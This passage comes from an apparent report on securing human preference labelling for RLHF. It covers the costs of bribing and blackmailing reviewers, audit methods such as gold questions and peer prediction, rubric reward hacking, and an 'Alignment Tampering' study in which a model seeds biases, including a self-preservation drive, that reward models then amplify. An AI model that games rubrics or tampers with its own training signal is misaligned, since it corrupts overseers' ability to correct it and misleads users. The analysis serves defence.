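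That price is probably too low, because the risk of detection rises with every bad label. If each bad label has a 0.1% chance of exposing the reviewer, the total risk reaches the 10% above after about 105 of them. A reviewer who corrupts all 1,000 of their comparisons has a 63% chance of exposure and would want at least $13,150. Bribing all five would cost about $65,800, still only 8% of what the developer pays for the labels. On a project with ten thousand reviewers, the attacker would have to bribe 500 people, which would cost more than $1 million even at $2,080 each.

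Blackmail costs the attacker less than bribery. Suppose somebody knows that the reviewer has used AI to do the grading, which the vendor punishes with dismissal, and threatens to report it. A reviewer who refuses loses the job and its $20,800, while giving in carries a 10% risk of losing it, an average loss of $2,080. The reviewer therefore has a financial reason to obey without being paid, although the blackmailer will still know the secret afterwards. A vendor can reduce this pressure by promising to treat a minor violation leniently if the reviewer reports the threat.

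### Insecure work lowers the price

Each row of the next table changes the terms of the job but keeps the 10% chance of detection.

| Terms of the job | Value of the job | Bribe threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $40 an hour, 20 hours a week, 26 weeks | $20,800 | $2,080 |
| The same, but only 4 more weeks expected | $3,200 | $320 |
| The same for 26 weeks, with similar work at $30 available at once | $5,200 | $520 |
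| $15 an hour, 29 hours a week, 26 weeks | $11,310 | $1,131 |
| $50 an hour, 20 hours a week, 26 weeks | $26,000 | $2,600 |
| $40 an hour, 20 hours a week, 52 weeks | $41,600 | $4,160 |

The $15 wage and 29-hour week are medians from AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at the computer for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available. A quarter relied on public assistance. People in that position may accept a smaller bribe than the formula predicts, because money this week matters more to them than wages they might earn in three months.

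Some reviewers may have less than four more weeks of work. AlgorithmWatch interviewed more than 50 contractors for Outlier and its competitors, and some described staying up at night to catch tasks before others took them. A migration researcher told the reporters that the job "can stop any day".

On the last day of a project, V is zero for a reviewer who doesn't hope for more work, so the threat of dismissal has no force. In a case outside AI, a data analyst at a technology company in Washington stole its data as his six-month contract was ending and used it to extort about $2.5 million, according to CyberScoop. Becker and Stigler proposed addressing the last-day problem with a pension that officials forfeit for misconduct. The equivalent for reviewers would be a bonus that the vendor pays after a final audit of their labels. But at a 10% chance of detection, a $2,000 bonus adds only $200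 to the threshold.

Holding back pay also gives a vendor a reason to accuse people falsely, since it keeps the money when it finds fault. Outlier's contractors already complain about lost earnings. In the petition *Stop Outlier AI (Scale AI) from Withholding Earned Wages from Contractors* (2026), which gathered 1,000 signatures in July, a worker alleged that the company had closed their account overnight without explanation and never paid the $170 they had earned. Nobody has verified the claim. Reviewers would trust a bonus only if an outside party decided whether it was paid.

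Wrongful dismissals weaken the deterrent too. If honest reviewers have a chance f of losing their jobs by mistake, staying honest protects only part of the job's value, and the threshold falls to

(p − f) × V

If f is 5%, the threshold in the main example halves to $1,040. Someone who expects to lose the account whatever they do has no financial reason to refuse a bribe.

### What better pay would buy

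Raising reviewers' pay makes bribery more expensive, but it costs the developer far more than it costs the attacker. In the example with 100,000 comparisons, a raise from $40 to $50 an hour would cost the developer $200,000. It would increase the attacker's costs by a quarter, or $2,600 on the low estimate and about $16,400 on the high one. The developer would spend between $12 and $77 for every dollar it added to the attacker's costs. A raise might deter a small company that wants a chatbot to praise its product, but it would hardly matter to a government.

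Improving detection is better value than the raise, if it works. A second review of one comparison in ten would cost $80,000. If that raised the chance of catching a bribed reviewer from 10% to 20%, it would double the threshold, while the raise increases it by only 25%. AATMF ranks the measures similarly, rating a second approval, random assignment and tamper-evident records "high", and fair pay and support only "medium". These ratings are opinions, as no one has measured how well any of these safeguards prevents bribery.

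The cost of longer tenure depends on how the vendor provides it. If there is work for only three-quarters of the hours, guaranteeing 20 paid hours a week raises the cost of each useful hour from $40 to about $53. Moving good reviewers straight from one project to the next costs much less. If that extends the average stay from 26 weeks to a year, the threshold doubles to $4,160. Explaining account closures and hearing appeals properly would also raise the threshold by lowering f.

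Better conditions reduce resentment and careless work, which the bribe threshold does not measure, and this is the stronger security argument for them. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 87% of respondents said they were regularly given tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Among those with a target time per task, more than half thought it was often too short for accurate work. If vendors fixed these problems, reviewers would make fewer honest mistakes, and a saboteur's deliberate errors would be easier to spot.

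### Reporting an approach

An attacker who wants to bribe several reviewers has to approach many more, and any of them can report the offer. Suppose one reviewer in ten accepts, so that recruiting five means approaching 50. If each person approached has a 5% chance of reporting the offer, the developer has a 92% chance of hearing from at least one. If each has a 1% chance, that falls to 39%. A confidential reporting channel that reviewers know about and trust could therefore be very valuable.

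If the vendor pays $1,000 for a genuine report of a bribe offer, a reviewer who takes the bribe gives up that money, so the threshold rises from $2,080 to $3,080. Getting the same increase through wages would take a 48% raise and cost about $385,000 on the example project, whereas the vendor pays the reward only when someone earns it. Vendors would have to investigate each report before paying, because two friends could easily stage a bribe and share the money.

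Reviewers need a way to send reports directly to the developer, because the project's managers may be involved and the vendor may lose the developer's business if the story comes out. Coinbase ended its relationship with TaskUs, as Weiss notes, and lawyers for Coinbase's customers accuse TaskUs of concealment, which it denies. Reviewers also need an assurance that their accounts will stay open during the investigation.

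Confidentiality agreements can discourage workers from reporting bribe offers. AlgorithmWatch found that Outlier makes workers sign non-disclosure agreements and forbids them to discuss who the client might be. Hiding the client's identity hampers both bribers and people using stolen accounts. But a nervous worker could conclude that reporting an offer would break the agreement, so vendors should state clearly that it wouldn't.

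Secrecy also makes conflict-of-interest rules harder to apply, because reviewers can't declare a conflict with a client they don't know about. The rules might require them to declare other employers, shares in AI companies and gifts connected with the work, but the vendor has to compare those declarations with its client list. A lawyer who rates legal answers could also have a stake in how a chatbot describes their own firm. Such rules mostly help honest people recognise a problem. Netflix's vice president took the kickbacks even though the company prohibited conflicts of interest and required staff to report gifts from potential suppliers.

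### Commercial bribery law

Bribing a private company's staff is a crime in many places. The United States has no general federal law against it, but many states do, and the Travel Act lets federal prosecutors bring charges when a bribery scheme that breaks state law crosses state or national borders. Prosecutors in the Amazon case brought charges under this act and for wire fraud. According to the US Department of Justice, the maximum sentence is five years for conspiring to violate the Travel Act and 20 years for conspiring to commit wire fraud. The actual sentences were much lighter. The former employee who recruited in India received ten months in prison and a $50,000 fine, and the longest term reported in the department's *Amazon seller and consultant sentenced to 20 months in prison* was 20 months.

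Articles 163 and 164 of China's Criminal Law cover taking and giving bribes in the private sector, according to 于 (2024) in *中国における商業賄賂罪*, a Japanese-language survey. Ge reports in *Two ByteDance employees receive prison sentences for illegally promoting content for profit* that a Beijing court applied the offence to a form of content ranking, jailing two former ByteDance employees who had taken about $91,800 to place videos in the trending section of the app Douyin.

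Enforcement is harder when the briber, the reviewer and the vendor are in different countries. US courts sentenced all five US-based defendants in the Amazon case, but the sixth, in India, remained a fugitive, according to the IRS's *Final two U.S. based defendants in Amazon bribery case sentenced*. Cross-border cooperation is still possible. In December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive announced that a former support agent had been arrested in India, as reported in Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

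These laws apply only if someone offers or takes a bribe. If a reviewer sabotages labels out of resentment, the vendor would probably have to rely on its contract, and would first have to prove that the bad judgments were deliberate.

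## Testing and auditing reviewers' work

Once a bad label has passed the identity checks, the vendor or developer can find it only by testing the reviewers' judgments, which is much easier before training. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), statistical tests on reward models revealed corruption of as little as 10% of the preference labels, while the usual accuracy score did not reveal the problem. But the statistical tests require several trained models or a reference known to be clean, which developers normally lack.

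Developers have not always tested reviewers closely. For its 2022 research on RLHF, Anthropic did not filter reviewers by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). It banned only a few reviewers, whose work was very poor. Anthropic hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more thoroughly checked one.

### Gold questions

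The vendor mixes gold questions, which are tasks with known answers, into ordinary work. One might pair a sound critique of a cover letter with a critique that discusses a job the letter never mentions. A reviewer who prefers the second critique has made a mistake, chosen without reading or lied.

Suppose a reviewer corrupts a fraction f of their items, and the vendor has hidden g gold questions among them. If the reviewer can't recognise the gold questions and corrupts items at random, the chance of failing at least one is

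1 − (1 − f)^g

With f = 2% and g = 50, this is about 64%. The table gives the chance for other values.

| Share of items corrupted | 10 gold questions | 50 gold questions | 150 gold questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 53% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Almost 100% |

At $40 an hour and 12 minutes per comparison, 50 gold questions cost $400 per reviewer. That adds 5% to the cost of a reviewer who labels 1,000 comparisons. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should equal the square root of the number of labels. For 1,000 labels, that means about 32 questions, which would expose the 2% saboteur only 48% of the time. The rule is for estimating a worker's general accuracy, which takes fewer questions than catching rare sabotage.

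Good gold questions are hard to find for preference labels, because people legitimately disagree about which output is better. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) say that a gold question must have a nearly certain answer and look like ordinary work. They use a reward model to select the comparisons it is most confident about, and suggest that experts then remove unsuitable ones. For the tenth of comparisons where the model was most confident, its predictions matched human labels more than 90% of the time on most of the six public datasets they tried. Developers using this method should choose a reward model from a trusted source, since one trained on corrupted labels could produce gold questions with wrong answers.

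Liu, Cai and colleagues also tested the questions on 90 paid participants. Some got hidden gold questions, while others got obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. The hidden questions were better at separating accurate participants from inaccurate ones. Obvious checks mainly show whether somebody is reading. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, one annotator passed checks like these but agreed very little with the others on one of the two questions that mattered.

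Gold questions also become less effective if the vendor reuses a small set, because workers start to recognise them and warn one another. Someone with many accounts sees more of the questions and is more likely to spot repeats. The answers need protection too. Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, reports that Scale AI left confidential training materials for several customers in Google Docs that anyone could open, and some that anyone could edit. Ticong doesn't mention gold questions, but a test would be useless if its answers were in such a file.

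### Where gold questions fail

The formula doesn't hold if the reviewer gives corrupt judgments on only one subject. Suppose a bribed reviewer judges honestly except when an output mentions a certain company. If no gold question mentions that company, the bribe won't cause the reviewer to fail any, whether the vendor asks 50 questions or 5,000.

Vendors have to pick comparisons with clear answers as gold questions, so they may leave out politics, disputed products and other subjects that an attacker is likely to care about. If a vendor instead drew 50 gold questions at random from ordinary work, and 2% of that work concerned the company, there would be a 64% chance that at least one question was about it.

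Vendors can write gold questions for sensitive subjects. A reviewer who corrupts half of the comparisons on a subject has a 97% chance of failing at least one of five gold questions about it. But it is hard to guess which subject a reviewer will corrupt. Covering 200 subjects with five questions each takes 1,000 gold questions, as many as the ordinary comparisons each reviewer in the example labels.

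Gold questions also can't test reviewers on close comparisons, because those have no certain answer. These comparisons are the easiest to swing, as the earlier arithmetic on split votes showed.

### One failure is not proof

Honest reviewers fail gold questions too. If they get 5% of them wrong, 92% of honest reviewers will fail at least one question out of 50. A saboteur who makes the same honest mistakes and also corrupts 2% of items has a 97% chance of failing at least one, so the vendor learns almost nothing from a single failure. With an honest error rate of 1%, the figures are 39% and 78%. A single failure is then stronger evidence of sabotage, but still far too weak to justify a dismissal.

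Researchers therefore usually wait for more evidence. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, put three attention checks into each bundle of 30 posts and excluded a participant's annotations only if the participant failed two. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, researchers reviewed heavily flagged annotators by hand and removed an annotator and all their annotations only after confirming that the work was poor.

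A manual review can also show that poor work has an innocent cause. For *Auto-Features* (2026), a dataset of car advertisements, researchers compared the answers of 44 annotator identities with an AI model's and, where possible, with one another's. Their original rule flagged an identity only if it did badly on both comparisons, and it flagged nobody because too few people had worked on the same items. The researchers then removed two identities that had done badly on the AI comparison alone. When they read every affected record, they found that both had misunderstood the task. One or both had, for example, matched the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a steering wheel. Better instructions might have prevented this, and an accusation of fraud would have been wrong.

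### Asking the same question twice

A vendor that has no known answers can show a reviewer some comparisons a second time, days or weeks later. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model the chance that the two answers match as

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Here η is the share of comparisons that the reviewer judges carefully, and δ is how often a careful reviewer still guesses. If δ is 10%, a reviewer who is always careful gives matching answers 95% of the time, compared with 86% for one who is careful on 80% of comparisons and 50% for one who chooses at random.

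Repeating items works even where honest people disagree, because it compares each reviewer only with themselves. It tests for carelessness, though, and Liu, Wang and colleagues don't assume that reviewers mean harm. A bribed reviewer who always favours the same company will give the same answer twice and pass. Repeated items might do better against rented accounts, since two people who share one account won't always agree.

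Removing inconsistent reviewers can change what the model learns. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets leaned in particular directions. When they left out the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. A vendor should therefore compare the labels before and after removing reviewers, because the removed answers may not be just random noise.

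### Second-level review

In second-level review, a more experienced person checks a sample of a reviewer's labels. If the sample is random and the checker recognises every bad label, the gold-question formula applies. Checking 100 labels from a reviewer who corrupts 2% of their labels has an 87% chance of exposing at least one bad label. If the checker recognises only half of the bad labels, the chance drops to 63%.

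The hard part of auditing preference labels is recognising a bad one. If 95% of careful people would choose output A, a careful reviewer and a careful checker will agree about 90% of the time, while a reviewer choosing at random will agree with the checker 50% of the time. If the split is 55 to 45, the careful reviewer will agree only 50.5% of the time, which is almost indistinguishable from guessing.

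A bribed reviewer who always chose B on such close comparisons would agree with the checker 45% of the time. To tell this reviewer from an honest one, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the fraud, the checker would need to judge about 700 close comparisons.

Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many labels an expert must check just to tell careful reviewers from less careful ones. On three of four public datasets, the expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels per reviewer, even with the best possible test. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its comparisons had a clear winner. At 40 comparisons a day, a reviewer takes two and a half working weeks to produce 500 labels. A company that can pay experts to check that many labels could have them do the labelling instead, but somebody would still need to check the experts' work.

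Vendors can learn more from each check by asking reviewers for reasons. PrivacyAlign's annotators had to explain every preference in writing, so a checker could see whether the explanation fitted the outputs. The annotators also had to commit to their own answer before seeing an AI-generated analysis, which they could then use to correct oversights. Second-level reviewers would also benefit from choosing their own label before seeing the original, because they may otherwise go along with it.

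### The spam on Bulba Experts

*Scale AI's Spam, Security Woes Plagued the Company While Serving Google*, published by Inc. magazine in June 2025, reported serious spam problems in Bulba Experts, a programme in which Scale AI's contractors trained Google's AI. Inc. had internal documents covering March 2023 to April 2024, according to Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. The programme was supposed to employ specialists, but contributors submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. A former queue manager, who approved contributors' work, said Scale AI's allocation team had once "dumped 800 spammers" into the team.

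Scale AI spokesperson Joe Osborne told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam", according to the extract in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025). Osborne said the company did this before sending anything to customers. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much spam, if any, reached Google's models.

These contributors apparently wanted easy money, and Inc. reported no attempt to make Google's AI behave in a particular way. Their work was easy to recognise, but the former manager said there weren't enough people to track the spammers down. If 800 people each submit 40 items a day, checkers have 32,000 items to review. A gold question would quickly catch someone who answers everything with nonsense, but much of this work was writing, which has no single correct answer, so somebody has to read it.

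The vendor also failed to keep out spammers it had already found, some of whom reportedly came back by using a VPN. The former manager said nobody verified the degrees that customers had asked for. Scale AI's memos also contained calls for bans on several countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela.

### Fast work and borrowed answers

Timing checks flag judgments that seem too quick to be genuine. A comparison with 600 words of text takes about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so a reviewer who finishes it in 20 seconds can't have read it all. They may be guessing, or a program may be doing the work. But they may also have spotted a disqualifying error in the first line, so vendors should look for a pattern of quick answers before acting.

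Vendors often already have data that can help distinguish tiredness from sabotage. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which examines how a reviewer's condition can shift their labels, notes that timestamps are often available. If a reviewer's judgments get worse towards the end of each long shift, tiredness is a likelier cause than sabotage. Even tracking keystrokes and mouse movements, as noyb alleges Outlier does, wouldn't expose a saboteur who reads both outputs and then chooses the worse one.

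Working unusually fast is one sign that reviewers are breaking the rules by letting AI do their work. One contractor on an OpenAI project told Cox in September 2026 that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Another, who admitted using AI, showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

Cox obtained the instructions for second-level reviewers who look for such cases. These reviewers must not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because detectors "are not reliable", and must not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. Besides speed, they look for repetitive wording and AI-style punctuation, but they should "judge the overall pattern, not one clue", and keep their suspicions to themselves. Supervisors on Bulba Experts, by contrast, had been advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, another detector.

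Researchers who collect written answers from online workers rely on similar signs. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had done this, of whom 44 had noticed workers using AI. Of these 44, 28 cited an AI-like writing style and 28 cited unusually fast work, but only five had used automated detectors. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell genuine answers from AI-assisted ones. Nine of the 155 people who answered the survey admitted using AI for parts of it.

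The dismissals on the OpenAI projects show that vendors catch some of this AI use. The share they catch is unknown, because nobody knows how many people got away with it or how many of those dismissed were innocent. The signs of AI use also come mostly from writing. A bare preference label has no style or punctuation, so a reviewer who copies an AI model's choice leaves little evidence besides the time it took. No check appears to have caught the contractor who told Cox about deliberately picking the worst outputs.

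Researchers can also make copying harder. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* blocked known AI browsing agents and flagged participants who selected and copied the text of an item. Anyone flagged during the comprehension check did not go on to the main task. This probably deters casual AI use, but honest people also select text, for instance to look up a word.

Reviewers who use AI can undermine a majority vote without contacting one another. If 30% of reviewers copy the same model's answer, and three randomly chosen reviewers judge each comparison, copied answers will form a majority on about 22% of comparisons. The model's biases then look like the considered opinion of several people.

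### Random assignment and majority votes

With random assignment, the platform decides who judges each comparison, and neither reviewers nor their managers can influence the choice. This helps most when several people judge each comparison and the majority decides. In the earlier calculation, 5% of reviewers were corrupt and three reviewers judged each comparison, so a corrupt majority decided about 0.7% of comparisons. With five reviewers per comparison, that share would fall to about 0.1%.

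These figures assume that the platform draws each reviewer independently from a large pool. The assumption fails if corrupt people hold several accounts or can choose their tasks, as the table shows for three reviewers per comparison.

| What the corrupt 5% of people can do | Their share of the judgments | Comparisons they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Use one account each, with random tasks | 5% | 0.7% |
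| Use five accounts each, with random tasks | 21% | 11% |
| Use one account each, and pick tasks on one topic ten times as often as others do | 34% on that topic | 27% on that topic |
| Use five accounts each and pick tasks in the same way | 72% on that topic | 81% on that topic |

As *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) notes, the system may even reject careful workers whom one person's accounts have outvoted.

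The platform should also keep assignments secret for as long as it can. *Adversarial Task Allocation* (2017) models an attacker who can compromise only one worker, after the defender has assigned the tasks. The attacker may know who got which task, or only the rule for assigning them. Randomness helps in the second case, because the attacker has to guess which worker matters most. When some tasks are worth more than others, the defender may do best to give the same task to several workers.

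Groups of reviewers should not all receive the same list of tasks either, or they could agree on a pattern of answers beforehand. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) describes a way to prevent this, in which at least two workers get each task, but workers who share one task also get different ones. This also lets the vendor compare each reviewer with many colleagues rather than just a few possible allies.

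Another defence is to give less weight to people who answer unusually many tasks. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) added simulated workers to real datasets until they supplied half of all labels. Some of these workers answered at random, while others colluded by giving the same answer. As their number grew, a simple majority vote became less accurate. The weighted vote lost less accuracy, especially against collusion. But the simulated workers were easy to distinguish because they answered every task. This weighting would not reduce the influence of colluding accounts with a normal workload.

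### Paying reviewers to tell the truth

All of these checks can also determine pay. A vendor could give a bonus to everyone who passes enough gold questions, but Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that reviewers will adjust to the pass mark. More questions make the result more predictable, so a reviewer can safely reduce their effort until they only just pass. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that pay that rises steadily with measured quality works better than a single bonus. Quadrupling the number of checks reduces the loss caused by imperfect monitoring by about three-quarters with steadily rising pay, but by only a little over half with a single bonus.

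Peer prediction can set such payments when nobody knows the true answer, by basing them on how each reviewer's answers relate to those of others. A good payment rule rewards only agreement that carries information about the outputs. If simple agreement were enough, reviewers could all choose the first output every time and still be paid.

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed such a rule for comparisons. Suppose Ana compares outputs A and B, Ben compares C and B, and Carla compares C and A. Each records +1 if the first output in the pair is better and −1 if the second is. Ana's payment is

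(Ana × Ben) − (Ana × Carla)

If A is better than B, then C is more likely to beat B than to beat A, so Ana expects a positive payment for saying +1. Suppose the Bradley–Terry scores are 1 for A, 0 for C and −1 for B. If Ben and Carla are honest, Ana earns 0.92 units on average for the true answer and loses 0.92 for the false one. If all three always choose the first output, she gets 1 − 1 = 0.

Under the assumptions of their model, Chen and colleagues proved that honesty is each reviewer's best response when the others are honest. No other strategy that everyone shares pays better, but reviewers earn exactly as much if they all reverse every answer, because both products in the formula keep their values. Payments therefore can't be used to tell a completely reversed dataset from an honest one, but a few gold questions would reveal the reversal.

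The proof also assumes that reviewers know only which output they privately think is better. Real reviewers can see other things, such as which output is longer. If a group agrees to rank outputs by length and its members are matched with one another, their answers are perfectly consistent. Each member then earns an average of two-thirds of a unit for three randomly chosen outputs. Honest reviewers would earn less because their opinions are never perfectly consistent.

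*Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han et al., 2025) analyses how large a colluding group must be to profit under an older payment rule that compares each reviewer with everyone else. In its example, 100 people each see a "high" or a "low" signal, and high signals are twice as common. An honest person earns 0.63 on average, and members of a group that always reports "high" earn more only if the group has at least 28 members. If members insist on not losing money even when their own signal is low, the group needs at least 45.

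Experiments suggest that people find such strategies. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 study by Gao and colleagues, in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds. The workers could see what each combination of answers would earn, and they quickly settled on false answers that paid better. Workers whose pay did not depend on their answers were more honest.

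This has led some researchers to prefer plain spot checks. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compared checks against known answers with payment schemes that combine such checks with peer prediction. The combined schemes it examined never needed fewer known answers to make honesty the best-paid choice, and the plain checks were simpler. Peer prediction may still make sense where experts are very expensive. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) proposes a scale for judging this, where 1 means a scheme works as well as checking every task and 0 means it works no better than random pay.

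The way bonuses are awarded also affects whether reviewers benefit from answering honestly. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and Xu, 2025) notes that the usual guarantees that honesty is the best strategy concern a reviewer's average score. If only the top tenth of reviewers get a bonus, a reviewer could benefit from a lie that lowers their average score but occasionally produces a very high one. For questions with two possible answers, the paper presents a scoring scheme that gives honest reviewers the best chance of reaching any given score.

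One person with several accounts is harder to guard against than a group of friends. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) argues that such a person can easily coordinate different answers across the accounts. They can also pool the earnings, so it doesn't matter if one account loses money. No payment rule can prevent collusion if one person controls all the accounts, but the right payments can still help if they control only some.

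Peer prediction is also weaker against bribery than against laziness, because the briber can reimburse the reviewer for the lost bonus. Suppose a unit in Chen and colleagues' scheme is worth 25 cents and every comparison is like Ana's. Each false label then costs the reviewer about 46 cents, or $460 for 1,000 of them. In the earlier example, a reviewer would want $13,150 to corrupt 1,000 comparisons, so covering the lost bonus would raise the bribe by less than 4%.

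## Ambiguous review guidelines and how to repair them

Gold questions, second-level reviews and bonuses all require somebody to know which output is better, and reviewers learn how to judge that from the written guidelines. If the guidelines are ambiguous, a reviewer can settle every unclear case in the same direction. Someone who supplies outputs can write ones that fit the wording of the guidelines but defeat their purpose. Someone who can edit the guidelines or managers' clarifications can change what hundreds of honest reviewers choose.

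No public report documents anyone using these methods to corrupt a model. The evidence consists of laboratory experiments, calculations and one documented security lapse.

### Close calls that always go the same way

Suppose a user asks which vacuum cleaner to buy. Output A recommends one brand, while output B compares three brands and leaves the choice to the user. The guidelines ask only for a "helpful" answer, and honest reviewers split 50/50. If 10% of the reviewers always choose A because they want the chatbot to promote that brand, their votes give A 10% of the total and the other reviewers add 45%. A's recorded share is therefore 55%, which gives a score gap of log(55/45), or about 0.20. With β = 0.1, the trained model writes A about 7.4 times as often as B.

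Now suppose the guidelines require reviewers to prefer a comparison unless the user asks for a single pick, and 90% of honest reviewers choose B. If the same 10% of reviewers always choose A, the recorded split is still 81 to 19 in favor of B. The attacker would need to control more than 44% of the reviewers to make A win.

These idealised figures assume that all reviewers do the same amount of work, that the original model was equally likely to write either answer, and that training reaches its theoretical optimum. They also treat one comparison in isolation, but honest labels on other shopping questions could weaken the preference for A, or the preference could spread to questions the attacker never saw. The contrast between the two cases is more reliable than the exact ratio of 7.4.

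As with other close comparisons, checking whether reviewers agree with their colleagues wouldn't expose the biased ones. They stand out only because their choices all favour the same brand.

When a reviewer compares two outputs and the guidelines conflict or favour neither, the reviewer can choose either output and defend the choice. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to judge which of two outputs was favoured by each of 21 principles for chatbots, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". In two public datasets of safety comparisons, at least two principles favoured different outputs on 15–20% of the pairs. On some of the other pairs, no principle favoured either output.

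Even when all the applicable principles favoured the same output, human reviewers chose the other one in 29% of cases in one dataset and 14% in the other. Some of these disagreements may not be reviewer errors, because the reviewers had never seen this list of principles and GPT-4o may have misapplied some of them. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) attributes such cases to people misreading or ignoring the text, and concludes that the principles enforced in practice can differ a lot from the written ones. Whatever the cause, a dishonest reviewer can go unnoticed when many honest reviewers also depart from the rules.

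Theoretical work suggests that feedback is most vulnerable to manipulation on questions where other reviewers have no view. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied labelers who misreport their preferences to steer the model. They proved that, under one existing training method, a single such labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, the labeler pretends to care enormously about a feature of the outputs that doesn't matter to anyone else. They also proved that, with k labelers, any method that removes every incentive to lie can do k times worse than the best possible model. Both results describe worst cases in a simplified setting, so they don't predict what one reviewer could do to a commercial chatbot. But they support the easy precaution of stating in the guidelines that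 promoting a brand unprompted is a fault, which gives the other reviewers a reason to vote against it.

### Outputs that fit the wording

A rubric can give its criteria different weights, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). The usual score is the share of the total weight that an output earns:

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

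As *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out, adding up criteria in this way lets an output make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. Suppose a rubric for feedback on a cover letter gives 5 points for finding the unsupported claim in paragraph two and 2 points for each of five minor criteria, such as a polite opening and clear headings. An output that misses the claim but meets all the minor criteria scores 10 out of 15. One that finds the claim and meets two minor criteria scores only 9, although it is more useful to the applicant. A person who writes training outputs could exploit this, and an honest grader who applied the rubric correctly would reward them.

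Models also learn to do this without an attacker. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Scale AI study, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on medical and scientific questions with an AI grader. Three stronger AI models then checked the grader's decisions. The share of newly credited medical criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, only implied what it required, or matched its general topic instead of its precise claim.

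The strong grader could not make up for flaws in the rubrics. The three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

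About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The facts a good answer should include are easy to list, but nobody can list every way an answer could mislead. If a criterion rewards advice to consult a healthcare provider, for example, a model can satisfy it by adding a stock disclaimer to every answer (*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, 2026).

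Mahmoud and colleagues found only a correlation between this imbalance and the decline, which doesn't prove that the imbalance caused it. They also ran each training set-up once and relied on AI judges. But their results show that a developer who looks only at rubric scores can mistake a worse model for a better one.

### Alignment tampering: a bias that comes with quality

Preference labels have a related weakness, because they record which output is better but not why. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a model that exploits this. When a prompt contained a certain common phrase, the model tended to write either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. A judge choosing the better answer will usually pick the one that mentions "AI", so the reward model learns to reward the word as well as the quality.

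GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the preferred answer contained the word "AI" in 41% of the resulting pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. The figures were similar, 36% and 1.3%, when human judges followed the same procedure in a survey. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself. When two answers had nearly the same content, it preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the one with "AI" 77% of the time.

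The next table gives the share of answers containing the word, before and after each procedure. In best-of-16 selection, the model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one.

| Procedure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO | 19% | About 100% |
| Best-of-16 selection | 20% | 60% |
| Best-of-16, with biased answers only slightly better | 11% | 33% |
| Best-of-16, with no trigger phrase | 45% | 97% |
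| RLHF on an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model, using the biased labels | 10% | 21% |
| RLHF on an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, using the biased labels | 11% | 15% |

When the biased answers were no better than the others, the bias did not grow. Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-16 test with nine more serious biases, including sexism, promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike, and a drive for self-preservation, and all nine increased. They also mixed pairs with the "AI" bias into an ordinary dataset, and the effect appeared once these pairs made up 5% of it. Several label-flip attacks also worked at 5%, but here the judges had labelled every pair correctly by the standard they were given.

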